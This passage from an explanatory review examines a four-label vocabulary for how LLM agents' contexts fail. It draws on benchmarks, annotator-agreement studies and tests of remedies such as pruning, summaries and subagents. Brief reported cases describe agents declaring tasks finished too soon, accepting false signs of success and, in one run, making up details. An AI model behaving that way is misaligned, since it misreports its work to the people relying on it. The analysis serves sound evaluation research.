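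For comparison, the researchers wrote another version of each conversation with two messages that clarified the same requirement without proposing a change. They also put the whole task, including the proposal and the decision, in a single message. In a final version, they stated the changed task directly to check that it wasn't harder than the original.

| Version of the task | Accuracy, one message | Accuracy, several messages |
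|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Original task with two clarifications | not tested | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| Changed task stated directly | 90.9% | not tested |

The single-message results are some of the clearest evidence for context clash. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points when the message contained an accepted change and by 7.5 points when it contained a rejected one, even though the context held no earlier answers from the model, the prompt was only slightly longer, and the user had stated the decision explicitly.

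In conversations with several messages, a rejected change lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, but two clarifications alone lowered it by 4.4. The contradiction therefore accounts for at most 3.6 points beyond the effect of extra conversation. An accepted change lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points more than the clarifications did.

A rejected change may do more harm because the last value mentioned is the wrong one. The context mentions four bags, then two, and then a decision against the change. A model that relies on the latest number will use two, which would be right only if the user had accepted the change. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that new errors often contained the rejected or replaced value, which fits this explanation. Accuracy also tended to fall further as users proposed and rejected more changes.

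The effect varied a lot between models. On average across the four kinds of task, a rejected change lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 19 points, GPT-5.6 Luna's by 9 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 3. Sonnet did worse after the clarifications than after the rejected change, mostly because its programming score fell from 88% to 58%. A contradiction can't explain that drop, because the clarifications changed nothing.

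*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested a more gradual kind of conflict, in which a user asks for a program and then changes the requirements over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behavior that had been correct earlier. By the last turn, GPT-4o's programs passed 72.4% of the checks on earlier behavior and DeepSeek-V3's passed 75.8%.

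Most of these losses followed requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs. Such requests can conflict with what the program did before, as when a function that used to reject text must now accept it. But the model also edits the program at every turn, and any edit can break something even when the instructions are consistent. The study has no comparison with the same number of edits under consistent instructions, so it can't show how much harm the conflicts did.

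### Notes about tools that no longer exist

An agent's saved notes can conflict with the tools it has now. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, tested this with a simulated online shop that began with 51 tools. They made 50 series of changes to it. Each series first added abilities, such as paying in instalments, then added shortcuts to information that had taken several calls to find, and finally removed some tools.

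Removing tools lowered the success rate of four of the five models tested. GPT-5 completed 56% of the steps in the original shop and 45% after the removals, while its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6. The researchers attribute the extra calls to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer worked. This looks like a clash between a tool's results and the agent's outdated information about the tool, though having fewer tools may also have made the tasks harder.

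The researchers then gave the agents records from an earlier version of the shop, either the full interaction history or a summary of it. Most models made fewer tool calls with either record, but their success rate stayed the same or fell. They seem to have relied on the old information and skipped some exploration, even where the shop had changed.

The form of the record mattered for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which did better with the full history than with no record, but worse with the summary. The summary also led it to make more calls. Li, Xie and colleagues suggest that the summary turned particular past calls into general statements about which tools were available. A summary may list a tool as available when the full history shows only that it worked on one earlier occasion, and the tool may have changed since.

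The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one model's behavior, and the researchers didn't test it by correcting the outdated statements in the summary. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often with both kinds of record. Wrong or obsolete tool calls were the most common failure in every version of the shop, including the original, where no tool was obsolete yet. This category therefore includes ordinary mistakes, and its size doesn't show how often outdated notes misled an agent.

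### Memories that are no longer true

New information often makes an old statement false without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should take the injury into account.

Their benchmark has 400 such cases, set in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half, both statements are about the same thing, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half require a further inference, like the one from a broken leg to cycling. The researchers asked about each case in three ways:

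- A direct question asks whether the old fact is still true.
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- A practical request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for a commute plan.

In each table cell, the first figure is for cases about the same thing and the second is for cases that need a further inference.

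| Model | Direct question | Loaded question | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

Gemini recognized that the old fact was outdated in 92% of the simpler cases, so it could usually find the new information. But it used that information in only 71% of the practical requests about the same cases. An agent can evidently recognize a conflict without acting on it, so testing it only with direct questions would make it seem more reliable than it is.

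The very low scores on loaded questions are harder to interpret. A loaded question is also the newest statement in the context, and it presupposes that the user still cycles, so a person might reasonably assume that the leg has healed. Some of the expected inferences are also weakly supported. In one case, a user mentions relentless dry heat and finding a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that they have left Portland.

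The benchmark also has no version without the old statement. If a model recommends cycling to a user with a broken leg, it may have given the old statement too much weight, or it may have failed to pick up the injury among 150,000 tokens of conversation. Repeating the request without the statement about cycling would help to separate these explanations.

Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that stores statements and retrieves them to answer questions. For direct questions, it retrieved the new statement 77.5% of the time, but the model still answered wrongly in 56% of those cases. When a new statement arrived, LightMem found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. The memory therefore kept both statements, with nothing to mark the older one as out of date.

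The researchers then built a system that, before saving a new statement, decides which old entries it invalidates. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. The system scored 78% and 75% on loaded questions but only 32% and 43% on practical requests, so marking a fact as outdated didn't ensure that the model would account for the change when planning.

### When several records disagree

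An agent may also retrieve documents that give different answers. The experiment with true and false notes about Baldrix Holdings is a small version of this problem. All the notes were about the same figure, so irrelevant text can't have caused the errors that Chen and colleagues found.

Stores that started with half their records false ended up mostly false more often than stores that started with nine in ten false. Labels showing where each record came from helped only when they were correlated with which records were true. This makes sense, because a label can help a model choose between two records only if one source is more reliable than the other.

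The notes in this experiment had no meaningful order, whereas a correction in an agent's context normally comes after the statement it corrects. The agent may still follow the old statement if its context repeats it, which may also be why a single reminder often had no lasting effect in the counting experiment.

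## Whether the four categories can be told apart

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make every email address in a customer database unique. The agent looks at the first few rows and writes in its notes that the email column has no duplicates. It then runs a migration, a script that changes the structure of the database, but the script fails. A query shows that 212 addresses occur more than once. The agent doesn't fix the duplicates. It reruns the same migration three times, and it fails each time. By now the agent's context contains 90,000 tokens, including the definitions of 40 tools it hasn't used.

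Each of Breunig's four labels fits this failure to some extent.

| Label | What it depends on | What fits in the migration run |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Whether a statement is false and the agent keeps using it | The note is false, and the agent acts as though it were true |
| Distraction | How long the context is and how the agent behaves | The context is long, and the agent repeats itself instead of making a new plan |
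| Confusion | Whether material is relevant | The task doesn't require the 40 tools |
| Clash | Whether parts of the context agree | The note and the query result contradict each other |

The four categories can overlap because each is defined by a different property of the context. Poisoning is about truth, distraction is about length, confusion is about relevance and clash is about consistency, so a context can have all four problems at once. Breunig's descriptions overlap too. He wrote that an agent with a poisoned goal would "repeat behaviors in pursuit of a goal that cannot be met", and repetition is also his main sign of distraction.

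The four categories also require different evidence. A reader can identify a clash from the text alone, because its definition doesn't require any effect on the agent. The other three depend on what the agent does. The 40 tools count as confusion only if the agent used them in some way, and it never called one. The tool definitions may still have influenced its choices, but a reader can't tell that from the log. Distraction also requires a long context, but Breunig set no minimum length.

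A failure can also come to fit another category partway through a run. Until the query came back, nothing in the context contradicted the false note. The query result gave the agent its first correct information about duplicates, but it also created a clash with the note. Any correction creates a clash if the harness appends it to the context and leaves the error in place.

Confusion and clash are the only pair that Breunig explicitly separates. He says the bad material in a clash "isn't irrelevant", so a single passage shouldn't be both superfluous and clashing. But a whole run can contain both useless tools and contradictory notes.

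The categories also overlap in real runs. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 74 had a reused error (roughly poisoning) and 68 had evidence against the error (roughly clash), so at least 74 + 68 − 95 = 47 runs, about half, must fit both labels. The number for clash could be a little lower, because in a multi-agent system the two sides of a contradiction may be in different agents' contexts.

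### One change for each label

The developer can find out which label describes the cause by restoring the context as it was just before the last rerun, changing one thing and letting the agent choose its next action. Repeating this 100 times with each version of the context shows how often the agent reruns the migration unchanged.

| Label | Change to the context | If reruns become rarer | If they stay as common |
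|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Correct the note, keeping its length | The false note contributed | The agent probably wasn't relying on the note |
| Clash | Replace the query result with an unrelated one of equal length, so that nothing contradicts the note | The contradiction did harm beyond that of the false note | The contradiction did no extra harm |
| Distraction | Replace the repeated attempts with varied ones of equal length | The agent was continuing a pattern in its history | The pattern probably didn't matter |
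| Confusion | Drop the 40 tools | The tools contributed, through their content or their length | The tools were probably harmless |

Dropping the tools also shortens the prompt, by about 7,500 tokens at the average size Atlassian reported, so if the agent improved, the developer would need a length-matched control to rule out length as the cause. The varied attempts must still show that the migration failed, because an agent that has lost the record of a call may make it again, as the CodeGym agents did. Even a clear result from the varied attempts would show only imitation, unless the developer repeated the comparison at several context sizes.

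Correcting the note causes a bigger problem, because it removes both the falsehood and the contradiction. If the agent then stops rerunning the migration, either could have been causing the reruns. Finding out which requires testing all four combinations of note and query result. The rerun rates below are invented.

| | Query result shown | Query result replaced |
|---|---|---|
| False note | 60% | 85% |
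| Corrected note | 10% | 15% |

The false note adds 50 points when the agent can see the query result and 70 when it can't. The effect of the contradiction itself is the difference:

(60 − 10) − (85 − 15) = −20.

With 100 replays of each version, this figure has a standard error of about 8 points. The contradiction helps here. "Clash" correctly describes the text, but a developer who resolved the conflict by deleting the query result would raise the rate of reruns from 60% to 85%. If the note instead added 70 points with the query result in view and 50 without it, the contradiction would cause 20 points of harm.

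A test that finds no effect doesn't always rule out the cause it tested. Suppose the false note and the earlier reruns are each enough on their own to make the agent rerun the migration. Correcting only the note won't stop it, and neither will varying only the earlier attempts, so the developer has to change both together to see an effect. If instead the agent reruns the migration only when both are present, either change will stop it, and poisoning and distraction will both be correct labels.

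Most developers will diagnose a failed run by reading its log, not by replaying it hundreds of times, and *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) suggests that they will often be mistaken. The researchers measured an agent's chance of success at different points in its runs. An annotator with a background in software engineering, who couldn't see those measurements, then looked for the mistake in 30 failed runs and marked one in 23 of them. Only two of the 23 marks fell within the stretch that the measurements showed to be decisive, and ten came after the point of no return. The language models that labelled the runs had similar difficulty. The study used one annotator and a small sample, but the annotator was careful, flagging only one of ten decoy runs.

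### How well annotators agree

Several groups have built failure taxonomies by having people read agents' runs. They usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

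Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) created MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They used grounded theory, in which researchers read the material before choosing any categories, describe each failure in their own words and gradually merge the descriptions. They identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 runs, and one run can have several. Some kinds often occur together, with correlations as high as 0.63.

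Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach in *AGENTRX*. Their annotators marked every failure in a run, then picked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered and gave that step exactly one of nine labels. A checklist of yes-or-no questions separates similar labels. For example, departing from a correct plan gets a different label from following a wrong one. The researchers derived the labels from three kinds of task, then applied them unchanged to 45 more runs from other collections.

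*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied only runs that ended in a plausible answer. It sorted hallucinations into five categories, according to whether the agent went wrong in planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use or dealing with a person. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) merged more than sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, without annotating any runs itself.

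| Taxonomy | Source of the categories | Number | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 150 runs | 14 | κ of 0.88 on 15 runs after three rounds, and 0.79 on new systems |
| AgentRx | 125 failed runs | 9 | Average κ of 0.89 on 30 runs |
| AgentHallu | 140 runs | 5, with 14 subcategories | 81.9% on the category, without a correction for chance |
| *Beyond the Leaderboard* | 27 papers | 6 | Not measured |
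| Breunig's four | A technical report, research papers and a leaderboard | 4 | Not measured |

If AgentHallu's five categories were equally common, chance agreement would be 20% and its agreement figure would correspond to a κ of about 0.77. The real value is probably somewhat lower, because chance agreement is higher when some categories are more common than others. The MAST and AgentRx figures also come from people who had worked with the definitions, and newcomers might agree less. An automated judge built on GPT-5 chose the same AgentRx category as the annotators in only 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the kind of task.

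Albayaydh and colleagues argue that their clusters are more credible because similar distinctions appear independently in several of the papers. That is reasonable, but they decided which categories counted as similar, and they acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

None of these categories exactly matches one of Breunig's. AgentRx's "invention of new information" resembles the start of poisoning, but it applies whether or not the agent uses the invention again. MAST's "step repetition" covers the behavior seen in distraction but doesn't require a long context. AgentHallu's category for unnecessary tool calls covers the most visible kind of confusion. The closest category to clash is probably AgentRx's "misinterpretation of tool output", in which the agent contradicts a result it has received. The cluster that Albayaydh and colleagues call long-horizon degradation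 from context accumulation could include all four.

No published study appears to have measured how well people agree on Breunig's labels. The closest evidence comes from Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), who asked annotators two similar questions in *TRAJDEBUG*.

In a study by Qi and colleagues, three computer science students found 381 errors in 50 failed agent runs. They sorted the 331 errors that weren't the main cause of failure into those the agent repaired (62%), those that persisted (31%) and those that stayed in the record without effect (7%). To label an error persistent, a student had to cite a later step that still relied on it, which is nearly Breunig's definition of poisoning. The students' agreement was low (κ = 0.38), although they had training and written rules. Qi and colleagues say they kept only unanimous labels, but their counts cover all 331 errors, which is hard to reconcile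 with so much disagreement.

Annotators marked the critical mistake in each of 486 failed runs from customer service and programming, and recorded whether it contradicted the task instructions, the earlier history or something in the same step. The second task resembles the test for clash. Agreement between annotators (κ) on where the mistake occurred was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for programming, though the researchers had already dropped 24 programming runs in which no two annotators chose the same step. Agreement on what the mistake contradicted was only 0.41 for customer service and 0.38 for programming.

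These runs also show how broad the definition of clash is. In about 98% of the labelled cases, the critical mistake contradicted either the instructions or the history. Once the mistake is in the context, the context contains both sides of the contradiction, so a strict reader could call almost all of these failures clashes. The share is so high partly because the annotation rules allowed a step to count as an error only if it involved an explicit conflict or inconsistency.

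Better rules can make annotators agree more often. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of risky agent runs, gives annotators eight rules for borderline cases and a fixed order in which to check its categories. If two categories fit a step, annotators use the one that comes first. A similar rule would give the migration failure a single label without revealing anything more about its cause. Annotators would label it poisoning if they checked for false statements first, and clash if they checked for contradictions first.

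Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to label. In *ATBench* (2026), which covers unsafe agent runs, three annotators matched the final label 85% of the time on the source of a risk and on the harm it caused, but only 67% on the kind of failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports κ values between 0.78 and 0.94 for labels on 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, so high agreement is possible even on long runs. But a language model assisted with the annotation, which may have led annotators toward the same answers.

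Even a label that everyone agrees on can cover several causes. Wang and colleagues found that the MAST label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of their 95 runs. In each of those 44, a check had approved something wrong. The original error was a poor decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in another 16, and a garbled handoff, a misread result or a faulty task description in the other 12. A developer who knows only that the check failed doesn't know whether it should have verified a fact, a decision or the task itself.

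### Failures that the four leave out

All four categories describe text that influences the agent too much or in the wrong way. Agents also fail when useful text influences them too little, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls a context miss. The agent claims that information in the context is missing, or doesn't use it when it should. The term describes the migration failure at least as well as any of Breunig's labels, since the agent had the query result and ignored it.

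Losing track of an instruction is similar, and it seems to be common. Among the programming failures that Qi and colleagues studied, 73% of the labelled critical mistakes contradicted the task instructions, and 24% contradicted the history. The four labels also don't cover information that is no longer in the context, such as details that a summary left out. MAST does include the loss of conversation history.

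Agents may also stop too early, as some did in LOCA-bench. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sorted 1,841 failed runs by agents that operate websites. In 246 of them (13%), the agent declared the task finished too soon. In another 1,134 (62%), it accepted a misleading sign of success. The researchers had altered the websites to make the tasks harder, so these shares don't apply to ordinary use.

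Only 123 of the failures (7%) were retry loops, but the share reached 25% on tasks that tested patience. The researchers think agents mistake a slow page for a broken one and try again. In a log, these loops could look the same as distraction, even though the cause is a slow website and the context may be short.

Many failures have little to do with bad context. Barke and colleagues traced a third of failed runs on retail customer-service tasks to requests that lacked necessary details. In a system that handled web and file tasks, safety filters or access restrictions caused 20% of the failures. Wang and colleagues traced 42% of the failures they studied to a wrong decision made with adequate information. Breunig set out to describe how contexts fail, so his four categories leave out causes such as access restrictions and poor judgment. But a developer who knows only those categories may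 blame the context for a failure that had another cause.

### The case for a rough vocabulary

The best argument for the four labels is that developers only need them as a guide to what to inspect. A developer who worked through all four in the migration example would look for false statements, repeated actions, unnecessary material and contradictions, and would find every suspected cause in the table of tests. Overlap between the categories does no harm when they are used this way. Albayaydh and colleagues likewise offer their own taxonomy as "a rough diagnostic checklist".

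Some evidence suggests that a diagnosis can be useful without being exact. Qi and colleagues built an automatic system that found the precise critical step in only about a third of failed runs on average. Yet when they turned its diagnoses into advice and reran the same tasks, success improved by an average of 10.8%. Other advice might have helped too, so the gain doesn't show that the diagnoses were right.

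The defence is much weaker when developers use the label to choose a fix. If the developer calls the migration failure "distraction", the obvious fix is to cut the history, which could delete the query result and leave the false note in place. If the developer calls it "confusion" and removes the tools, the agent may rerun the same migration with a shorter prompt.

It is also too easy to find a possible cause for a failure. Any long run will probably contain something false, repetitive or superfluous, and the agents that Qi and colleagues studied repaired most of their lesser errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) shows why failed runs should be compared with successful ones. MAST's "incorrect verification" appeared in 94% of the failed runs by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, but also in 50% of its successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful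 ones.

A developer can make the same comparison with Breunig's labels by mixing successful and failed runs and having somebody label them without knowing which is which. If false notes are just as common in the successful runs, they probably don't explain the failures. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed about 22 minutes per run, so labelling 50 runs would take one person around 18 hours.

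## What the remedies reveal about the causes

Developers often test a diagnosis by trying a remedy, and they take improvement as proof that the diagnosis was right. For example, if an agent succeeds more often after they delete old tool results, they conclude that the old results were misleading it.

That conclusion is justified only if the remedy changed nothing else. Deleting old results also shortens the prompt and leaves room for more steps, and either could explain the improvement.

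### Breunig's six tactics

The table lists the six tactics Breunig proposed. He himself paired tool loadout with confusion and summarization with distraction. The other pairings follow from his definitions.

| Tactic | What it does | What it should relieve | Evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Adds only passages relevant to the request | Confusion | None |
| Tool loadout | Includes only relevant tool definitions | Confusion | Two studies of tool selection |
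| Quarantine | Splits a job among agents with separate contexts | Confusion, distraction | Anthropic's research system |
| Pruning | Deletes unneeded text | Confusion | One shortened Wikipedia article |
| Summarization | Replaces the history with a summary | Distraction | Google's remark about the Pokémon agent |
| Offloading | Keeps notes outside the context | Distraction | Anthropic's "think" tool |

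None of these tactics specifically targets false statements or contradictions. A false note about the task is still relevant, so a program that prunes irrelevant text will probably keep it, and a summary may copy it. The tactics are therefore better tests of confusion and distraction than of poisoning and clash.

Breunig offered no measurements for retrieval. Chroma's comparison of short excerpts with a full conversation history supports using retrieval, but it changed several things at once.

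Tool loadout has the same problem, since a shorter list of tools also shortens the prompt. A technique used at Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, could separate the two effects. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Lessons from Building Manus*, Yichao Ji (2025) advises against adding or removing tools mid-task, because this invalidates the cached computation and confuses the model when its history mentions tools that are no longer defined. Manus instead keeps every definition in the prompt and blocks the model from generating the names of tools it shouldn't use at that step. If blocking helped as much as deleting, the harm would come from having too many options, not from the length of the definitions. Ji gives no figures for either method.

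### Quarantine and the 90.2% gain

In a quarantine, a lead agent hands parts of a job to subagents. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only its findings, so the pages it reads never enter the lead agent's context.

Breunig's evidence came from Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*. A Claude Opus 4 agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal set of research tasks. One task was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

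The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. A language model graded the results, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic credits the success mainly to token use rather than clean contexts: a team of agents can "spend enough tokens" to reach an answer. On BrowseComp, the set of hard web-research questions, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. That is a correlation on a different test from the one that produced the 90.2%, but it makes higher token use a serious alternative explanation.

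The two explanations are hard to separate, because a single agent that used as many tokens would accumulate a huge context. In a fair comparison, the single agent would get the same number of tokens, split across several independent attempts, with the best answer chosen.

Subagents can also make things worse. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own agent harness, which offers subagents and automatic summaries, on LOCA-bench's 128,000-token environment. The model succeeded in 26.7% of runs, compared with 34.0% in the plain loop. In some runs, it launched many subagents to collect quiz and assignment details but didn't give them the tools they needed. The subagents returned nothing, so the model redid the work itself and later made up some of the details.

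The model used separate contexts badly, so that failure doesn't show that they are useless. Even when a remedy helps, the size of the benefit can depend heavily on the implementation. Letting Claude write programs that call tools raised its score to 40.0% with the researchers' version and 49.3% with Anthropic's.

### Pruning and summarizing old history

Breunig demonstrated pruning with Provence, a small model that deletes text that isn't relevant to a question. He gave it the Wikipedia article on Alameda, California, and asked about ways to leave the city. It cut 95% of the article, and Breunig was happy with what remained. This shows that Provence can find relevant passages, but he didn't test whether a model answered better with the shortened article.

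To support summarization, he cited Google's remark about the agent repeating actions once its context passed 100,000 tokens. But the Pokémon harness already summarized the agent's history every 100 turns, so the remark is odd evidence that summarization fixes the problem.

Anthropic later published figures for a form of pruning in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. When a context nears its limit, the platform deletes old tool results but keeps a record that each call happened. This improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, it cut token use by 84% and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have failed for lack of context space.

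An agent may understand everything in its context and still fail because the window is full, which isn't one of the four failures Breunig describes. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 29% gain came from avoiding such failures. On LOCA-bench, clearing old results raised scores by only one to three points.

Lindenbauer and colleagues directly compared pruning with summarizing in SWE-agent. In some runs, a placeholder replaced old tool results. In others, a model summarized 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten intact. The table gives the share of programming tasks solved and the average cost per task.

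| Model | Full history | Old results replaced | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

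Both methods roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups. Neither raised the success rate by a statistically significant amount in any set-up, and both lowered it significantly for Gemini with thinking. If old tool results had been badly misleading these agents, removing them should have helped more. In this setting, the old results seem mostly to have added unnecessary cost.

Replacing old results leaves the agent's own reasoning and actions in the context, including any false statements and repetitive behavior, while a summary replaces those too. Summaries did no better, so the experiment gives no sign that the agents' old reasoning and actions did much harm either. This evidence is limited, because a summary can preserve a mistake.

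Summaries made some agents work longer. With thinking turned off, Gemini averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with placeholders and 50 with its full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

The settings also mattered. Keeping the latest ten results worked well in SWE-agent but badly in another harness, OpenHands, until the researchers raised the number to 58. They think OpenHands needed more because it keeps failed retries in the history, while SWE-agent deletes retries caused by syntax errors. A developer who had tried only ten results in OpenHands might have wrongly concluded that the agent needed all of its old results.

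### The "think" tool takes nothing out of the context

Breunig called offloading perhaps his favorite tactic and cited Anthropic's "think" tool as evidence. He described the tool as a place for a model to keep notes "that don't cloud its context".

The "think" tool makes the context longer. According to the definition given to the model, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The "think" tool*, the tool will "just append the thought to the log". The model writes a thought as a tool call, the harness adds it to the history, and the model reads it again on every later turn.

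The gain of up to 54% comes from tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work. Anthropic reports that the success rate on airline tasks rose from 37.0% to 57.0%. But to reach 57.0%, the model used both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests, and the baseline had neither. With the tool alone, the model scored above the baseline but well below 57.0%. Anthropic doesn't report a run with the prompt alone, so we can't tell how much the tool contributed to the combined gain.

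On retail tasks, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%, and on programming tasks it added 1.6%. In most cases, Anthropic now recommends the model's built-in extended thinking instead. These results are evidence that extra reasoning helps, but they don't measure the benefits of moving text elsewhere.

Anthropic's memory tool is real offloading, because the model saves notes to files and opens them when it needs them. Combining the tool with clearing old tool results improved performance on the internal search tasks by 39%, compared with 29% for clearing alone. Adding the memory tool to clearing therefore raised performance by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic gives no result for the memory tool by itself.

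Zeng and colleagues did test a memory tool by itself. They also tested "context awareness", in which the harness removes nothing from the context but adds a short note after each tool call on how much room is left. The table shows success rates in the 128,000-token environment.

| Model | Plain loop | Old results cleared | Memory tool | Context awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
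| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Gemini gained 12 points from being told how much room it had, more than from any method of deleting text. It also worked longer, averaging 142,000 tokens per run instead of 101,000. So an agent can fail in a large environment partly because it stops too early, and a message about its budget can correct that without deleting any text. DeepSeek did worse with the same message, and its runs got shorter. With 75 runs per score, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

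### Cleaner context or more searching?

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied early stopping in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* by running four large open models on three sets of research questions and sorting the runs by how they ended. As contexts grew, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, long before their context windows were full. They often did this even on questions that they answered correctly in other attempts.

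The researchers then tested seven ways of managing the context. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-397B on 100 BrowseComp questions, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Correct | Gave up or uncertain and wrong | No answer within the limits | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Old results deleted at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
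| Only the latest three turns kept in full | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Subagents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Every method raised accuracy and also increased the number of tool calls by a factor of nearly two or more. Xia and colleagues therefore describe context management as a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each question to get better answers.

A rough calculation shows how far extra attempts could go without any improvement in the agent's judgment. Suppose the harness gives the agent one fresh attempt whenever it gives up or ends with an uncertain wrong answer, and these attempts succeed as often as the first ones. Accuracy would rise to

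35.0% + 53.4% × 35.0% = 53.7%,

about the same as with subagents. The real gain from one retry would be smaller, because the agent gives up more often on hard questions.

Still, the old context seems to play a part in stopping the search. When Xia and colleagues told agents, up to twice per run, to keep searching, the rate at which Qwen gave up or ended uncertain on BrowseComp only fell from 53.4% to 53.0%. Among runs of similar length, GLM-4.7 was also more likely to end this way if more of its steps were failed attempts. Hard questions could explain that pattern, since they cause both failed attempts and giving up, but they can't explain why a summary kept the agent searching when an instruction didn't.

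Keeping an agent from giving up does not necessarily make it more accurate. In one experiment, lowering the threshold for summaries from 64,000 tokens to 32,000 cut the share of runs that gave up or ended uncertain from 20.2% to 2.4%. But accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs, because more agents reached the limit without answering.

Xia and colleagues also ran something close to the comparison missing from Anthropic's result. They gave the plain agent several independent attempts, threw out those where it gave up or sounded uncertain, and took a majority vote of the rest. They compared this with the best context management at a similar number of tool calls. Context management did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, where agents often gave up. The plain agent did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch, where they gave up less often. So extra effort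 can explain the whole gain in some tasks but not in others.

Many search agents now use "discard-all", which deletes all the tool calls and starts again from the question. This removes every false statement, repeated action, irrelevant page and contradiction at once, so when it helps, we can't tell which of them did the harm. According to *AgentSwing* (2026), a run with discard-all is a series of shorter attempts, each less likely to reach an answer but more likely to be right when it does. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports gains of about ten points on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp. It suggests that restarting also helps because agents often overflow their contexts after beginning with a poor search plan, and a restart lets them choose a new one.

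A restart also discards what the agent has learned. With discard-all and a final check of the answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 14 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on the harder questions of *LoHoSearch* (2026), where it reached 16.8%. *GLM-5* (2026) reports better results when the agent also kept the most recent rounds in full between restarts.

### Should an agent see its own mistakes?

All these methods delete some failed attempts along with other content. Ji thinks this is often a mistake. Under the heading "Keep the Wrong Stuff In", he advises builders to leave a failed action in the context with the error message it produced, because the model is then less likely to try something similar. He bases this on experience at Manus and gives no figures.

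In the self-conditioning experiment, a history of wrong totals made models produce more wrong totals, which appears to support the opposite advice. But nothing in that history marked the totals as wrong, and the user just named the next word. In Ji's case, the program crashes or the website returns an error, so the agent can see both what it did and what went wrong.

The *DeLoop* experiment is the closest test of Ji's claim. Its agents were much less likely to repeat a useless tool call when the record of that call was still in the context. This result supports keeping the record of a failed action, but only to stop agents from repeating exactly the same call.

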